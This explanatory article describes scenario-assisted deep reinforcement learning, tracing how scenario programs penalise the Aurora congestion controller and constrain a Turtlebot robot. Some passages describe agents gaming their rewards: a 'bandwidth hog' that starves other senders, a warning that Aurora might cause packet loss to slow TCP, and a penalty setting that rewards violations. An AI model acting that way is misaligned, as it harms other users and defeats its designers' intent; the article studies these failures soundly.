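# Scenario-assisted deep reinforcement learning for enforcing behavioural requirements

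## How agents learn from reward, and how designers write requirements as scenarios

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network, called the agent, to make decisions by trial and error. After each decision the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the network so that later decisions collect more reward. Researchers have used the method for games, driving, manufacturing and internet traffic control. An agent that collects a lot of reward may still behave in ways its designers dislike, and they can rarely predict this because the network's numerical weights don't show how it will behave. *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues, 2022) proposes a remedy borrowed from software engineering. Designers write each behavioural requirement, which states what the agent must or must not do over a sequence of steps, as a small executable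 program called a scenario. The scenarios run beside the agent during training and signal when an action breaks a requirement.

### The learning loop

Training proceeds in discrete time steps. At step *t*, the agent observes the state of its environment, *s<sub>t</sub>*, and picks an action, *a<sub>t</sub>*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, *R<sub>t+1</sub>*. For an agent that mixes hot and cold water in a tank, the state might be the temperature and water level, the action might be adding one portion of hot or cold water, and the reward might be a number that rises as the temperature nears its target. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is called its policy. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy, taking the state as input and outputting the choice of action.

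Training aims at more than the next reward. It tries to maximise the return, a discounted sum of all the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1$$

The discount rate γ sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. A reward ten steps after the next one carries about 35% of the next one's weight at γ = 0.9, and about 90% at γ = 0.99. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the largest immediate reward. With γ = 1, all rewards weigh the same, which is safe only for tasks that end, since otherwise the sum of rewards can grow without limit.

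The designers can tell the agent what they want only through this one number. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto advise that a goal should specify what the designers want to achieve and leave open how. That is good advice for performance, because learning may find methods no designer would have thought of. But many requirements concern how the agent achieves its goal. In the water tank example, Yerushalmi and colleagues note that many strategies keep the temperature steady. Some of these pour hot water twice in a row, which the designers may want to rule out. If strategies with and without the double pour earn the same return, training does not favour the one the designers would have picked, and which one the agent learns depends on chance in initialisation and exploration.

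Sometimes the reward itself encourages a bad habit. An agent that controls how fast a computer sends data, and is rewarded for the data it gets through, can score well by repeatedly raising its rate while other senders on the same link get too little bandwidth. Yerushalmi and colleagues call such an agent a "bandwidth hog". Longer training won't fix this, because the habit helps the agent score well.

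Some requirements are also hard to express as a reward. The reward is usually a function of the current state *s<sub>t</sub>* and action *a<sub>t</sub>*, but "never two portions of hot water in a row" also depends on the previous step. Unless the state records the last pour, no formula in *s<sub>t</sub>* and *a<sub>t</sub>* can detect a violation. Designers can add a counter to the state and a term to the reward, which may be sensible for a single requirement. With ten requirements, they would have ten counters and ten terms in one formula, and a colleague would struggle to tell which requirements it contained. A scenario keeps its own record of what has happened and is separate from the others, so designers can read, change or remove it without touching the rest.

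### From charts to programs

Research on automated driving uses the word "scenario" differently, to mean a traffic situation in which an agent is trained or tested. Abdelhamid, Vater and Ajanovic (2025), in *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making*, train their agent on 3,000 artificial scenarios of this sort, in which a car ahead brakes, cuts in and then brakes, or swerves away to reveal a car that is slowing hard. These scenarios contain no rules about the agent's conduct. The closest equivalent in that system to a scenario in the sense used here is a separate safety layer, the shield, which stops an action that would lead to a collision or take the car off the road.

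The use of scenarios as requirements dates back to the 1990s and grew out of a problem with message sequence charts. Engineers commonly draw these charts with vertical lines for the parts of a system, arrows between the lines for messages, and time running down the page. Damm and Harel (2001), in *LSCs*, objected that such a chart doesn't make clear whether it shows something the system can do or something it must do every time. Their live sequence charts, which they first described in a 1998 technical report, let engineers specify which they mean. An existential chart has to match only one run of the system, while a universal chart applies to every run. Whenever a universal chart's stated condition holds, or its opening series of events (the pre-chart) has taken place, the rest of the chart must follow. In their example of an automated railcar, a car that receives a destination must ask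 for permission to depart, get an acknowledgement, start its engine and engage it, in that order. The same notation can express forbidden scenarios, which are sequences that must never happen. Most of the requirements that researchers later applied to learning agents are of this kind.

At first, such charts only described a system, which programmers then wrote separately. A later method, play-out, made the charts executable. At each step, it selects an event that some chart enables and that violates no chart. In 2010, Harel, Marron and Weiss brought this principle from a special diagram tool to Java in *Programming Coordinated Behavior in Java*, and called it behavioural programming. Papers from this line of work call a scenario a "b-thread" or a "scenario object", and a set of scenarios that run together a "b-program". Bar-Sinai, Weiss and Shmuel (2018) brought the approach to JavaScript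 in *BPjs*. A Python library, BPpy, made it easy to connect the approach to the common reinforcement learning tools, which are also in Python.

### Request, wait for, block

A scenario program repeats one short cycle.

1. Each scenario runs its own code until it reaches a point where it has to coordinate with the others. There it declares which events it requests, which events it waits for without requesting them, and which events it blocks. Then it pauses.
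2. When all the scenarios have paused, the program selects one event that at least one scenario requests and that no scenario blocks.
3. The scenarios that requested this event or waited for it resume, and run on to their next declaration. The others stay where they are, and their declarations remain in force.

Harel and colleagues give the rule of selection exactly. Each scenario *i* is a system of states, and each of its states *s<sub>i</sub>* carries a set of requested events, *R<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>)*, and a set of blocked events, *B<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>)*. With *n* scenarios, an event *e* can happen if and only if

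$$e \in \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} R_i(s_i) \quad \text{and} \quad e \notin \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} B_i(s_i)$$

Under this rule, one request is enough to make an event possible, but a single block rules it out, however many scenarios request it. When several scenarios request the same event, one occurrence satisfies all of them. The rule often allows more than one event, and the definition does not specify which one happens. The Java library chooses by fixed priorities, while other implementations choose at random or look ahead for a choice that will lead to a good outcome.

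Scenarios appeal to designers because a new requirement means writing a new scenario but usually not changing the old ones. Designers don't have to specify how the requirements combine, because the cycle does that. *What Petri Nets Oblige Us to Say* (Elyasaf, Yaacov and Weiss, 2022) compares scenarios on this point with Petri nets, an older diagram language for systems in which several things happen at once. Its example is a railway level crossing, with rules such as "a train may not enter while barriers are up". In a Petri net, the modeller must also draw the mechanism that links one rule to another. The three researchers examined a published model of the crossing from 1987 and two from 2016, and found that the linking mechanism in all of them was faulty, excluding some valid sequences of events and allowing others that nobody had intended. Their own version has four scenarios, one for each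 rule, and no such mechanism. They work on behavioural programming and chose an example that suits it, so the comparison is hardly neutral, but errors in models that had been in print for years suggest that combining rules by hand is difficult.

Scenarios share only events with one another, a limitation that Elyasaf (2020) describes in *Context-Oriented Behavioral Programming*. A requirement like "do not use the GPS when battery is low" is hard to express this way, because there may be no event that reports the battery level. Programmers work around this with global variables, but then they can no longer check the program formally. Elyasaf's solution is a shared store of facts that scenarios can query and update. The same limitation arises when a scenario program monitors a learning agent. In the 2022 design of Yerushalmi and colleagues, scenarios had access to the agent's actions and their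 own internal state, but not to the environment. They could therefore support a rule about repeated actions, but not one about, say, the distance to a wall.

### The water tank

In *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yaacov, Weiss and colleagues (2025) introduce the Python library with a small program for filling a tank, adapted from Harel, Marron and Weiss's 2012 account of behavioural programming. One scenario requests a portion of hot water three times, and another does the same for cold water. Together they allow all 20 possible orders of the six portions.

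Suppose the designers then decide, for safety, that two portions of hot water must never come in succession. They add a third scenario and leave the first two unchanged. The new scenario waits for a portion of hot water, blocks hot water until the next event occurs, and then starts again. Four of the 20 orders satisfy the new requirement: HCHCHC, HCHCCH, HCCHCH and CHCHCH (H for hot, C for cold).

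The program produces one of these four only if its early choices are lucky. Here is what happens if it selects cold water in the first three rounds.

| Round | Requested | Blocked | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hot, cold | nothing | cold |
| 2 | hot, cold | nothing | cold |
| 3 | hot, cold | nothing | cold |
| 4 | hot | nothing | hot |
| 5 | hot | hot | nothing: the program stalls |

By the fifth round, the cold-water scenario has finished. Hot water is the only event still requested, and the safety scenario blocks it until another event occurs. No other event can occur, so the tank stays at four portions instead of six.

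A count by hand shows that the three scenarios permit eight different runs. Four are the complete orders above. The other four, CCCH, CCHCH, CHCCH and HCCCH, stall with one or two portions of hot water still outstanding. If the program tosses a fair coin whenever both kinds of water are available, each run has a probability of one eighth, so half of all attempts stall. Fixed priorities make the result certain. If the program prefers hot water, it produces HCHCHC and finishes, and if it prefers cold water, it produces CCCH and stalls.

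None of the scenarios contains a mistake, and each looks like a faithful translation of its requirement when read alone. The run stalls because a request does not guarantee that the requested event will happen. Harel and colleagues write that the program defers a blocked request until the block lifts, or "forever". The safety scenario still works in the stalled run, since two portions of hot water never come in succession. It states a safety requirement, meaning that something must never happen, and a block can enforce that completely. "Three portions of hot water" is a liveness requirement, meaning that something must eventually happen, which blocking cannot bring about.

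A stricter rule may prevent the jam. Bar-Sinai and colleagues use a scenario that makes cold and hot water alternate strictly, starting with cold. That leaves a single run, CHCHCH, which always finishes. But it also rules out three orders the designers had no objection to, and it works only because the numbers of hot and cold portions are equal. With four portions of hot water and three of cold, strict alternation stalls before the last portion, while the milder rule still allows HCHCHCH. So whoever writes a restriction has to know what the other scenarios request, which the approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

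### Finding jams, and jams that keep running

The BPjs tool can find such runs automatically by exploring every state that a scenario program can reach. It reports a deadlock wherever all requested events are blocked, together with the sequence of events that led there. The search takes longer as the number of joint states increases, and that number grows quickly with the number of scenarios. Yaacov and colleagues measured this in 2025 on enlarged versions of the water program. The largest, with 90 portions and three cold-water scenarios, had 519,151 states. BPjs, which visits states one at a time, had not finished after 60 minutes. A checker that analyses each scenario separately and then represents the combined states by logical formulas took 7.4 seconds, but it ran out of time on a program with 36 different events, where BPjs needed about a minute. A bounded variant, which searches only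 up to a fixed number of steps, handled both programs. Designers can use such a search to find deadlocks in their requirements before training, but it does not show what a trained network will do.

*Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive* (Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss, 2024) describes a failure that is harder to notice than a stalled program, because the program keeps running. Three kinds of train use a level crossing. Passenger trains may approach at any time, while freight and maintenance trains must each approach at least three times, so their scenarios make three requests each. A scheduler then requires a maintenance train between any two freight trains, and a new scenario blocks freight after each freight train until a maintenance train has passed. If the three maintenance trains come first, followed by one freight train, the second freight train has to wait for a maintenance train that no scenario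 will ever request. Two of the three freight trains never arrive, but a search for deadlocks finds nothing because passenger trains can still approach.

The three researchers' remedy is an additional mark, "must-finish", which can be put on any state of a scenario where something required has yet to happen. The freight scenario is marked until its third train has approached. A run counts as live only if, at every point in the run, each scenario will later reach an unmarked state. The marks define the good runs, but to produce one, the program must avoid early choices that lead to trouble much later. The researchers offer two methods for this, one of which has a reinforcement learning agent select the events, with a reward that reflects the marks.

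### Where a scenario can act on a learning agent

A scenario program that runs beside a learning agent treats each of the agent's actions as an event, and designers can let the program's blocks take effect at several points. They can leave the agent free to take blocked actions but reduce its reward each time it does, as Yerushalmi and colleagues proposed in 2022. They can count violations separately from the reward and train the agent to keep the count under a limit. They can use action masking, which removes blocked actions from the agent's choices before it picks one. Or they can leave training unchanged and add override rules, which replace the finished network's forbidden actions at run time. According to Yerushalmi and colleagues, earlier work that combined scenarios with deep reinforcement learning had mostly guarded trained agents in this way. Under a penalty or a violation limit,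 the agent can always take a blocked action, so it never stalls as the water tank did, but it may break the rule. Masking and override rules enforce the rule as long as the scenarios leave the agent another action to take.

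## An internet congestion controller penalised for repeated rate increases

Yerushalmi and colleagues tested the penalty on Aurora, a neural network that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. The experiment used only one controller and one scenario, but its details let a reader work out by hand what the rule should have done and compare that with the reported numbers.

### What Aurora observes and controls

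Computers that share an internet link each set their own sending rate. When together they send more than the link can carry, the excess packets wait in a queue, which delays traffic, and once the queue is full the link drops packets. A sender has no direct measure of the link's capacity or how many others are using it, so it has to estimate conditions from the acknowledgements it gets for packets that arrived. The procedure it uses to set its rate is called a congestion control protocol. The default in Linux is CUBIC, a variant of the internet's standard protocol TCP. CUBIC cuts its rate sharply after any lost packet, even if the cause was a poor wireless signal and the link had spare capacity.

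Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, replaced the handwritten procedure with a learned policy, which they named Aurora. It divides time into short intervals and keeps its rate fixed within each one. After an interval it computes three statistics from the acknowledgements:

- the latency gradient, which is how fast the delay is rising or falling;
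- the latency ratio, which is the interval's mean delay divided by the lowest mean delay of any interval so far;
- the sending ratio, which is the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged.

The network's input is a short history of these statistics, usually ten intervals, or thirty numbers. Its output is a single number, *a<sub>t</sub>*, which changes the previous rate *x<sub>t−1</sub>* to

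$$x_t = \begin{cases} x_{t-1}\,(1 + 0.025\,a_t) & \text{if } a_t \ge 0 \\ x_{t-1}\,/\,(1 - 0.025\,a_t) & \text{if } a_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

An output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5%, and an output of −1 exactly undoes that. The reward for each interval is

$$10 \times \text{throughput} - 1000 \times \text{latency} - 2000 \times \text{loss}$$

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a proportion of the packets sent. On a link that delivers 300 packets a second with a delay of 0.2 seconds and 1% loss, the reward is 3,000 − 200 − 20 = 2,780.

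Aurora trained on simulated links, but in Jay and colleagues' tests it used nearly the full capacity of links of up to 128 megabits per second, more than 20 times the fastest link in its training. However, it trained as the only sender, and its reward did not account for others. Jay and colleagues listed fairness among the open problems. They warned that Aurora might not be friendly to TCP, and that training the two together could make matters worse, because the agent might learn to cause packet loss so that TCP slows down. They asked whether anyone could train the agent to "play well" with other protocols, and Yerushalmi and colleagues took up that question.

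### How the scenario program changes the reward

The scenario program for Aurora has three events: an increase in the rate, a decrease, and no change (a hold). Aurora outputs a continuous number, and the 2022 paper does not give the cut-off below which a change counts as a hold.

 Each training step then runs as follows.

1. The agent picks an action, *a<sub>t</sub>*.
2. The environment carries it out, moves to a new state and computes a candidate reward, *R̃<sub>t</sub>*.
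3. The scenario program receives the same action as an event.
4. If a scenario was blocking that event, the program changes the reward.
5. The agent receives the resulting reward, *R<sub>t</sub>*, and learns from it as usual.

The reward rule is

$$R_t = \begin{cases} \alpha \tilde{R}_t - \Delta & \text{if a scenario blocks } a_t \\ \tilde{R}_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad -1 \le \alpha \le 1,\quad \Delta \ge 0$$

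Here, blocking an action only marks it for a penalty. When no scenario has an event left to trigger, the program waits for the agent's next action instead of terminating. This all happens inside the training environment, so the learning algorithm needs no changes.

The constant α sets how much of the candidate reward the agent keeps after a violation, from all of it at α = 1 to none at α = 0. The formula then subtracts a penalty Δ, so at α = 0 the agent receives −Δ. Yerushalmi and colleagues chose α = 0 and report "Δ = −4.5", which conflicts with their own condition that Δ is at least zero. With that value, the formula would give the agent a reward of 4.5 for every violation. Since violations fell steeply, the intended reward must be −4.5 per violation, or Δ = 4.5 in the formula.

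### The scenario, traced by hand

The experiment used one scenario, which forbids three rate increases in a row. It keeps a counter that starts at zero. A decrease or a hold resets the counter and lifts any block. After an increase, the code as printed compares the counter with *k* − 1, which is 2 for *k* = 3. If they are equal, it blocks further increases. Otherwise, it adds one to the counter. Here is what happens when Aurora raises its rate four times and then holds.

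| Step | Action | Counter afterwards | Penalty under the printed code | Penalty under the written description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | increase | 1 | no | no |
| 2 | increase | 2 | no | no |
| 3 | increase | 2, and the block begins | no | yes |
| 4 | increase | 2 | yes | yes |
| 5 | hold | 0, and the block ends | no | no |

The paper's text describes blocking further rate increases after two, which makes the third a violation. The printed code checks the counter before incrementing it, so it penalises only the fourth. Incrementing the counter before the check would fix this.

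It is hard to tell which version of the code ran. The printed code would let an agent raise its rate three times, hold once and repeat this forever without a penalty. Yerushalmi and colleagues counted three or more increases in a row as a violation, so such an agent would have had one violation every four steps. The trained agent had far fewer. The code that ran therefore probably blocked the third increase, unless the count included only actions that the scenario had blocked.

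### Fewer violations, slower learning

Yerushalmi and colleagues compared an agent trained on Aurora's original reward with one trained alongside the scenario, keeping all other Aurora settings the same. The original agent averaged 35 to 45 violations per 400-step training episode (9–11% of steps), while the penalised agent averaged one or two (about 0.34%), roughly thirty times fewer.

Both agents reached a similar reward, but the penalised one took about 40,000 epochs and the original about 3,000. Yerushalmi and colleagues attribute the delay to the extra constraint the agent had to learn. Their violation counts suggest a slightly different explanation, in which the agent stopped making long runs of increases early on and spent most of the 40,000 epochs learning to control congestion without them. The straight line they fitted to the penalised agent's counts starts at only 2.2 violations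 per episode and barely slopes, whereas the original agent's line starts at 39.5. However, a straight line could hide a short burst of violations at the very beginning.

The counts come from training, when an agent still picks its actions partly at random to explore. The paper has no separate count for the finished policy, so the 0.34% does not measure how Aurora would behave in use.

### Why the size of the penalty matters

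Whether an agent breaks a rule depends on both the penalty and the later reward expected from breaking it. In an example with invented numbers, Aurora has just raised its rate twice. Holding the rate would bring a reward of 1 now and 9 later. A third increase would bring 12 later, plus whatever the reward rule gives for that step.

| Choice | Reward now | Later reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| hold | 1 | 9 | 10 |
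| third increase, no scenario | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| third increase, penalty of 1 | −1 | 12 | 11 |
| third increase, penalty of 4.5 | −4.5 | 12 | 7.5 |

With a penalty of 1, the increase is still the better choice, so the agent learns to break the rule. With a penalty of 4.5, it learns to hold its rate. The break-even penalty in this example is 2, but it depends on the value of the increase. If the third increase brought 16 later, it would total 11.5 even after a penalty of 4.5, and the agent would take it. A fixed penalty therefore doesn't prevent violations when the gain from breaking the rule exceeds the penalty.

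Yerushalmi and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by trial and error. Penalties below 2 were too weak to enforce the rule, and penalties of 10 or more disrupted learning of the main task. They don't explain the disruption, but a rough calculation suggests one reason. An untrained agent that randomly raises its rate on half of its steps completes a run of three increases on one step in eight. A penalty of 10 then reduces its reward by an average of 1.25 per step, compared with 0.56 for a penalty of 4.5. If an ordinary step earns around 1, the larger penalty outweighs the other rewards the agent could learn from, and the quickest way for the agent to avoid it is to stop raising its rate altogether.

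Under the printed formula, an ordinary step on the links used in training can earn thousands of points, as in the example of 2,780. With α = 0, a violation on that link would reduce the reward by 2,782 points at a penalty of 2 and by 2,790 at a penalty of 10, a difference too small to explain why one leads to failure and the other to disruption. The software must have scaled the reward down before the scenario program changed it, although neither paper's text mentions this. Using the printed formula with a penalty of 4.5 would therefore not reproduce the experiment.

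Setting α to 0 also lets the agent gain from some violations, because it receives −4.5 for a blocked increase however bad the candidate reward was. A violation therefore raises the reward on any step that would have earned less than −4.5. Heavy congestion can produce such steps. On the slowest training link, which carries 100 packets a second, a full queue of 2,981 packets takes about 30 seconds to clear. The printed formula deducts 30,000 points for a delay that long and gives at most 1,000 for throughput. If the software divided rewards by a thousand, the step would earn about −29, and a run of increases would replace that with −4.5 when Aurora most needs to slow down. The low violation count suggests that the agent seldom exploited this. Setting α to 1 removes the incentive, because a violation then always lowers the reward by 4.5.

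### A low violation count and a fair share of the link

The rule was meant to stop Aurora from taking bandwidth that other senders need. The violation count does not measure whether the rule achieved this, and the numbers are reason to doubt that it did.

The original agent's 9–11% is not clearly a sign of greed. A sender that decided by coin toss whether to raise its rate at each step would complete a run of three or more increases on 12.5% of steps, slightly more often than Aurora did. If the software counted only from the fourth consecutive increase onward, the coin-toss figure would be 6.25%, and Aurora would be above it. A controller that hovers around the right rate, with as many steps up as down, would produce plenty of such runs without harming anyone.

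The rule also limits the number of consecutive increases regardless of their size, so three increases of 0.01% violate it but two of 2.5% don't. Suppose Aurora's output stays between −1 and 1, so that no single increase exceeds 2.5%. Without the rule, Aurora can double its rate in about 28 steps. If it holds its rate steady for one step after every second increase, it never breaks the rule and doubles its rate in about 42 steps. The rule therefore makes a greedy sender take about 50% longer to reach a given rate, but doesn't stop it. It slows a harmless sender just as much. In training, Aurora could start at 30% of a link's capacity, and filling an otherwise empty link from there takes 49 steps without the rule and 73 with it.

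A direct test would put Aurora on a link with other senders and measure what each one gets. Yerushalmi and colleagues did not report such a test. Mbrice and Liu (2026), in *Fair-Aurora*, ran one on their own reproduction of Aurora, without scenarios. They used Jain's fairness index, which for *N* senders with throughputs *x<sub>i</sub>* is

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i\right)^2}{N \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i^2}$$

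The fairness index equals 1 when all shares are the same and 1/*N* when one of *N* senders takes everything. Mbrice and Liu tried three changes to Aurora: a penalty on throughput above an estimated fair share, two extra inputs about the competition, and a larger penalty for packet loss. They tested each version against an unmodified Aurora and then against CUBIC.

| Version | *J* against an unmodified Aurora | Throughput against CUBIC (Mbps) | Ratio |
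|---|---|---|---|
| unmodified | 0.901 | 3.03 to 0.32 | 9.5 |
| fair-share penalty | 0.876 | 3.24 to 0.25 | 13.0 |
| extra inputs | 0.863 | 3.17 to 0.28 | 11.4 |
| heavier deduction for loss | 0.873 | 2.35 to 0.45 | 5.2 |

The fair-share penalty targeted fairness far more directly than a rule about three rate increases, but it made Aurora less fair to CUBIC. Against another Aurora, the fairness index rose from 0.806 to 0.876 as the penalty's weight increased from 0.5 to 2, then fell to 0.638 at a weight of 5. Mbrice and Liu suspect that the heavily penalised agent learned to take bandwidth at the start, when it had the link to itself, and then keep it. Even at the best weight, the penalised agent and its Aurora competitor shared the link less evenly than two unmodified Auroras did.

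This is a course report with one training run per setting, and it contains slips, such as the statement that the index can fall below 0.5 with two senders, which the report's own formula rules out. The ratio of 9.5 should also be interpreted with care. CUBIC lost an average of 24% of its solo throughput when competing with the unmodified Aurora, so it was probably already performing poorly on many of these links before Aurora joined. But the results show how a penalty can change an agent's behaviour without making it any fairer, which a count of violations would not reveal.

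### A reward that depends on memory the agent lacks

The reward depends partly on the scenario's counter, which Aurora can't observe. On a link with plenty of spare capacity, the delay is constant and no packets are lost, so every latency gradient is 0, and every latency ratio and sending ratio is 1. Aurora's thirty inputs are therefore the same whether it has just raised its rate twice or held it steady, but another increase earns −4.5 in the first case and the normal reward in the second.

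When the state and the action don't determine the reward, the agent can only learn from averages. On the spare link, the best it can do is raise its rate with a fixed probability *p* at each step, which leads to violations on *p*³ of steps. Repeating a pattern of two increases and a hold means increasing on two thirds of steps, but increasing that often at random leads to violations on about 30% of steps. To get violations down to 0.34%, the agent must increase on only 15% of steps. It could still keep its average rate level by making a few large increases and many small decreases. The 2022 paper doesn't report how often the penalised agent raised its rate, so the agent's low violation count could come from avoiding long runs of increases or from making few increases. On a busier link, delay and loss respond to the sending rate, so the inputs carry traces of recent actions and the agent may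 do better than chance.

Reward machines, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, are one solution. A reward machine is a small state diagram. Each event moves the machine from one state to another and determines the reward. The agent sees the machine's current state along with its usual observations. The rule for Aurora would need three machine states.

| Machine state | After an increase | After a decrease or a hold |
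|---|---|---|
| no recent increase | go to "one increase" | stay |
| one increase | go to "two or more" | go to "no recent increase" |
| two or more | stay, with a reward of −4.5 | go to "no recent increase" |

Once the agent sees this state, the reward is predictable again, and the agent can learn to increase the rate twice, hold it, and repeat. Because the machine is known in advance, the learning algorithm can also work out at each step what the same action would have earned in the other two machine states, and learn from those cases.

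The scenario's counter already serves as this machine, so for Aurora the change would mean passing the counter to the network as an additional input. Yerushalmi and colleagues present it as an advantage that the scenario program does not change the interface between agent and environment, and a network trained their way can run without the scenarios. Adding the counter as an input would change that interface, and the network would need something to keep the count for as long as it is in use.

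### Penalties and potential-based shaping

Researchers often add terms to a reward to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping. *Categorizing methods for integrating machine learning with executable specifications* (Harel, Yerushalmi and colleagues, 2023) classifies the scenario penalty as reward shaping. However, the best-known result on shaping concerns added terms that do not change which policy is best, and a penalty for violations is useful only if it changes which policy is best.

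Ng, Harada and Russell proved that result in 1999. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. A move from *s* to *s′* then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole run, these extra rewards cancel except for one term. Each later state's discounted potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted at the next step. In a task without end, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the extra rewards sum to −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>), where *s*<sub>0</sub> is the starting state. This shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same, though the agent may learn faster.

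Suppose Aurora's rule were written as potential-based shaping, with the scenario's counter included in the state. The state just after a violation has a potential of −4.5, and all others have 0. With γ = 0.99, the agent loses 0.99 × 4.5 = 4.455 when it commits the violation. One step later it leaves that state and gains 4.5, which discounting reduces to 4.455, so the loss and gain cancel. A scenario penalty is never offset in this way, so it can turn the agent away from a policy that the original reward ranks first. The designers therefore lose the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, and must check that the new best policy is one they want.

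### The 2023 journal version and later use

The 2022 paper is a self-described "work-in-progress report". The next steps it lists are larger sets of scenarios, penalties that distinguish slightly from extremely undesirable actions, rewards for desirable actions, and general criteria for choosing the penalty. Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues published a journal version, *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Based Modeling*, in 2023. Its abstract claims more broadly that the method can make an agent adhere to "multiple constraints of interest", but the evaluation is still a case study in internet congestion control.

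Much of the follow-up came from the same researchers. They tried a fixed penalty on a robot and then, according to the survey by Harel and colleagues, separated the penalty for violations from the reward. Later work retrained Aurora with rules learned from examples and, separately, guarded it with run-time rules. The Hebrew University's research portal lists seven Scopus citations for the 2022 paper by Yerushalmi and colleagues and six for the journal version. Mbrice and Liu penalised the same controller in 2026 to try to make it fairer, but they do not cite either version.

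## A wheeled robot trained with three rules as constraints

The penalty that kept Aurora from repeated rate increases worked only within a narrow range of values, which its designers found by trial and error. Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, tried to avoid this manual search. They trained a small robot with three scenarios at once, counted violations of each scenario separately from the reward, and had the training algorithm adjust the weight of each count.

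### Finding a target without a map

The robot is a Turtlebot3, a wheeled platform common in robotics research. It has to reach a target without a map and without hitting anything. Its network receives nine numbers: seven distance readings from a lidar (a laser rangefinder), and the distance and direction of the target. It has two hidden layers of 32 neurons each and three outputs, one each for moving forward, turning left and turning right. Each turn rotates the robot by 30° on the spot. With about 1,500 adjustable weights, the network is tiny by the standards of the field. The researchers trained it in a simulator they built on the Unity3D game engine.

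The reward at each step is

$$R_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the robot reaches the target} \\ -1 & \text{if it collides} \\ 3\,(dist_{t-1} - dist_t) - 0.001 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *dist<sub>t</sub>* is the distance to the target. The last line pays the robot for getting closer and deducts a little for every step, to encourage speed.

Agents trained on this reward usually reached the target, but they tended to make three kinds of unnecessary turns. They turned back and forth on the spot, made a long series of turns one way when a few the other way would have been enough, and sometimes turned when the target was straight ahead and the path was clear.

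The reward does little to discourage any of this. Without discounting, the rewards for progress add up to three times the total distance gained, whatever the route, so two successful runs from the same starting point differ only by 0.001 for each extra step. The unconstrained agents averaged about 33 violations of the three rules per episode. Even if each violation was a separate wasted step, together they would reduce the total reward by 0.033, compared with the reward of 1 for arriving. Discounting increases the penalty for delay somewhat, but the designers clearly objected to wasted turns much more strongly than the reward penalised them.

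### The three scenarios

After the robot turns, *Avoid back-and-forth rotation* blocks turns in the opposite direction until the robot moves forward. The printed Python code is stricter. It adds each new block to a list and empties the list only after a forward move, so if the robot turns back, both directions are blocked until it moves forward. A robot that turns left, right, right and left before moving forward has reversed twice, but the code counts three violations if the scenario receives every action, including the blocked ones. The reported number of violations may therefore exceed the number of reversals.

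*Avoid turns larger than 180°* counts consecutive turns in one direction. Corsi and colleagues set its constant *k* to 7 because each turn is 30°, although six turns already make 180° and the seventh makes 210°. The code is even more lenient because it doesn't count the first turn and, like the scenario for Aurora, checks the counter before adding to it. A hand trace shows that it starts to block after the eighth turn, so the first violation is the ninth, at 270°. A robot can therefore turn 240° to the left without breaking any rule, even though turning 120° to the right would bring it to the same heading.

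*Avoid turning when clear* blocks both turns when the target is straight ahead and the front lidar reading shows a clear path. Each event here includes the agent's observations, unlike the events in Aurora's scenario program, so a scenario can test the distance to a wall.

The rules also close loopholes in one another. An agent could satisfy the first rule by never turning right, but it would then need eleven left turns to face a target 30° to its right, and the second rule would count the last three as violations. The first rule depends on the agent's previous action, which the network doesn't observe. This matters less than it did for Aurora because a turn shifts the lidar readings and the target's direction, so the network can learn to choose a turning direction consistently from what it observes.

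None of the three rules ever forbids moving forward, so the robot always has a permitted action, though it may be a bad one. If the robot has turned away from one wall and now faces another, the rules may forbid both turns, and it can obey them only by driving into the wall. During training, however, it can still break the rules and turn.

### From a penalty to a constraint

Each scenario *k* supplies a cost, which is 1 on a step where the agent takes an action that this scenario blocks and 0 otherwise. Over an episode, the costs add up to the number of violations. For a policy π, *J<sub>R</sub>*(π) is the expected total reward and *J<sub>C<sub>k</sub></sub>*(π) the expected number of violations of rule *k* in an episode. The designers set a limit *d<sub>k</sub>* for each rule and look for the policy that solves

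$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

This is a constrained Markov decision process, a standard framework in safe reinforcement learning. Designers specify how many violations they will tolerate instead of how much reward to deduct for each one, and the limit is usually easier to decide.

Ordinary learning algorithms maximise a single number, so a common approach folds the constraints into the objective with Lagrange multipliers. Each rule gets a multiplier λ<sub>k</sub> ≥ 0, and training looks for a solution to

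$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \Bigl[\, J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k \bigl(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\bigr) \Bigr]$$

Corsi and colleagues print the minimum and maximum reversed, with the policy minimising and the multipliers maximising. Taken literally, the formula would select the policy that earns the least reward among those at or above the violation limits. The gradients they derive from it are the usual ones, so this looks like a slip and probably did not affect the experiments.

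For fixed multipliers, the expression in brackets amounts to the original reward minus λ<sub>k</sub> for every violation of rule *k*. At any given moment, then, the agent trains under a penalty much like Aurora's. The difference is that the penalty changes as training goes on. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard update, in which η is a small step size:

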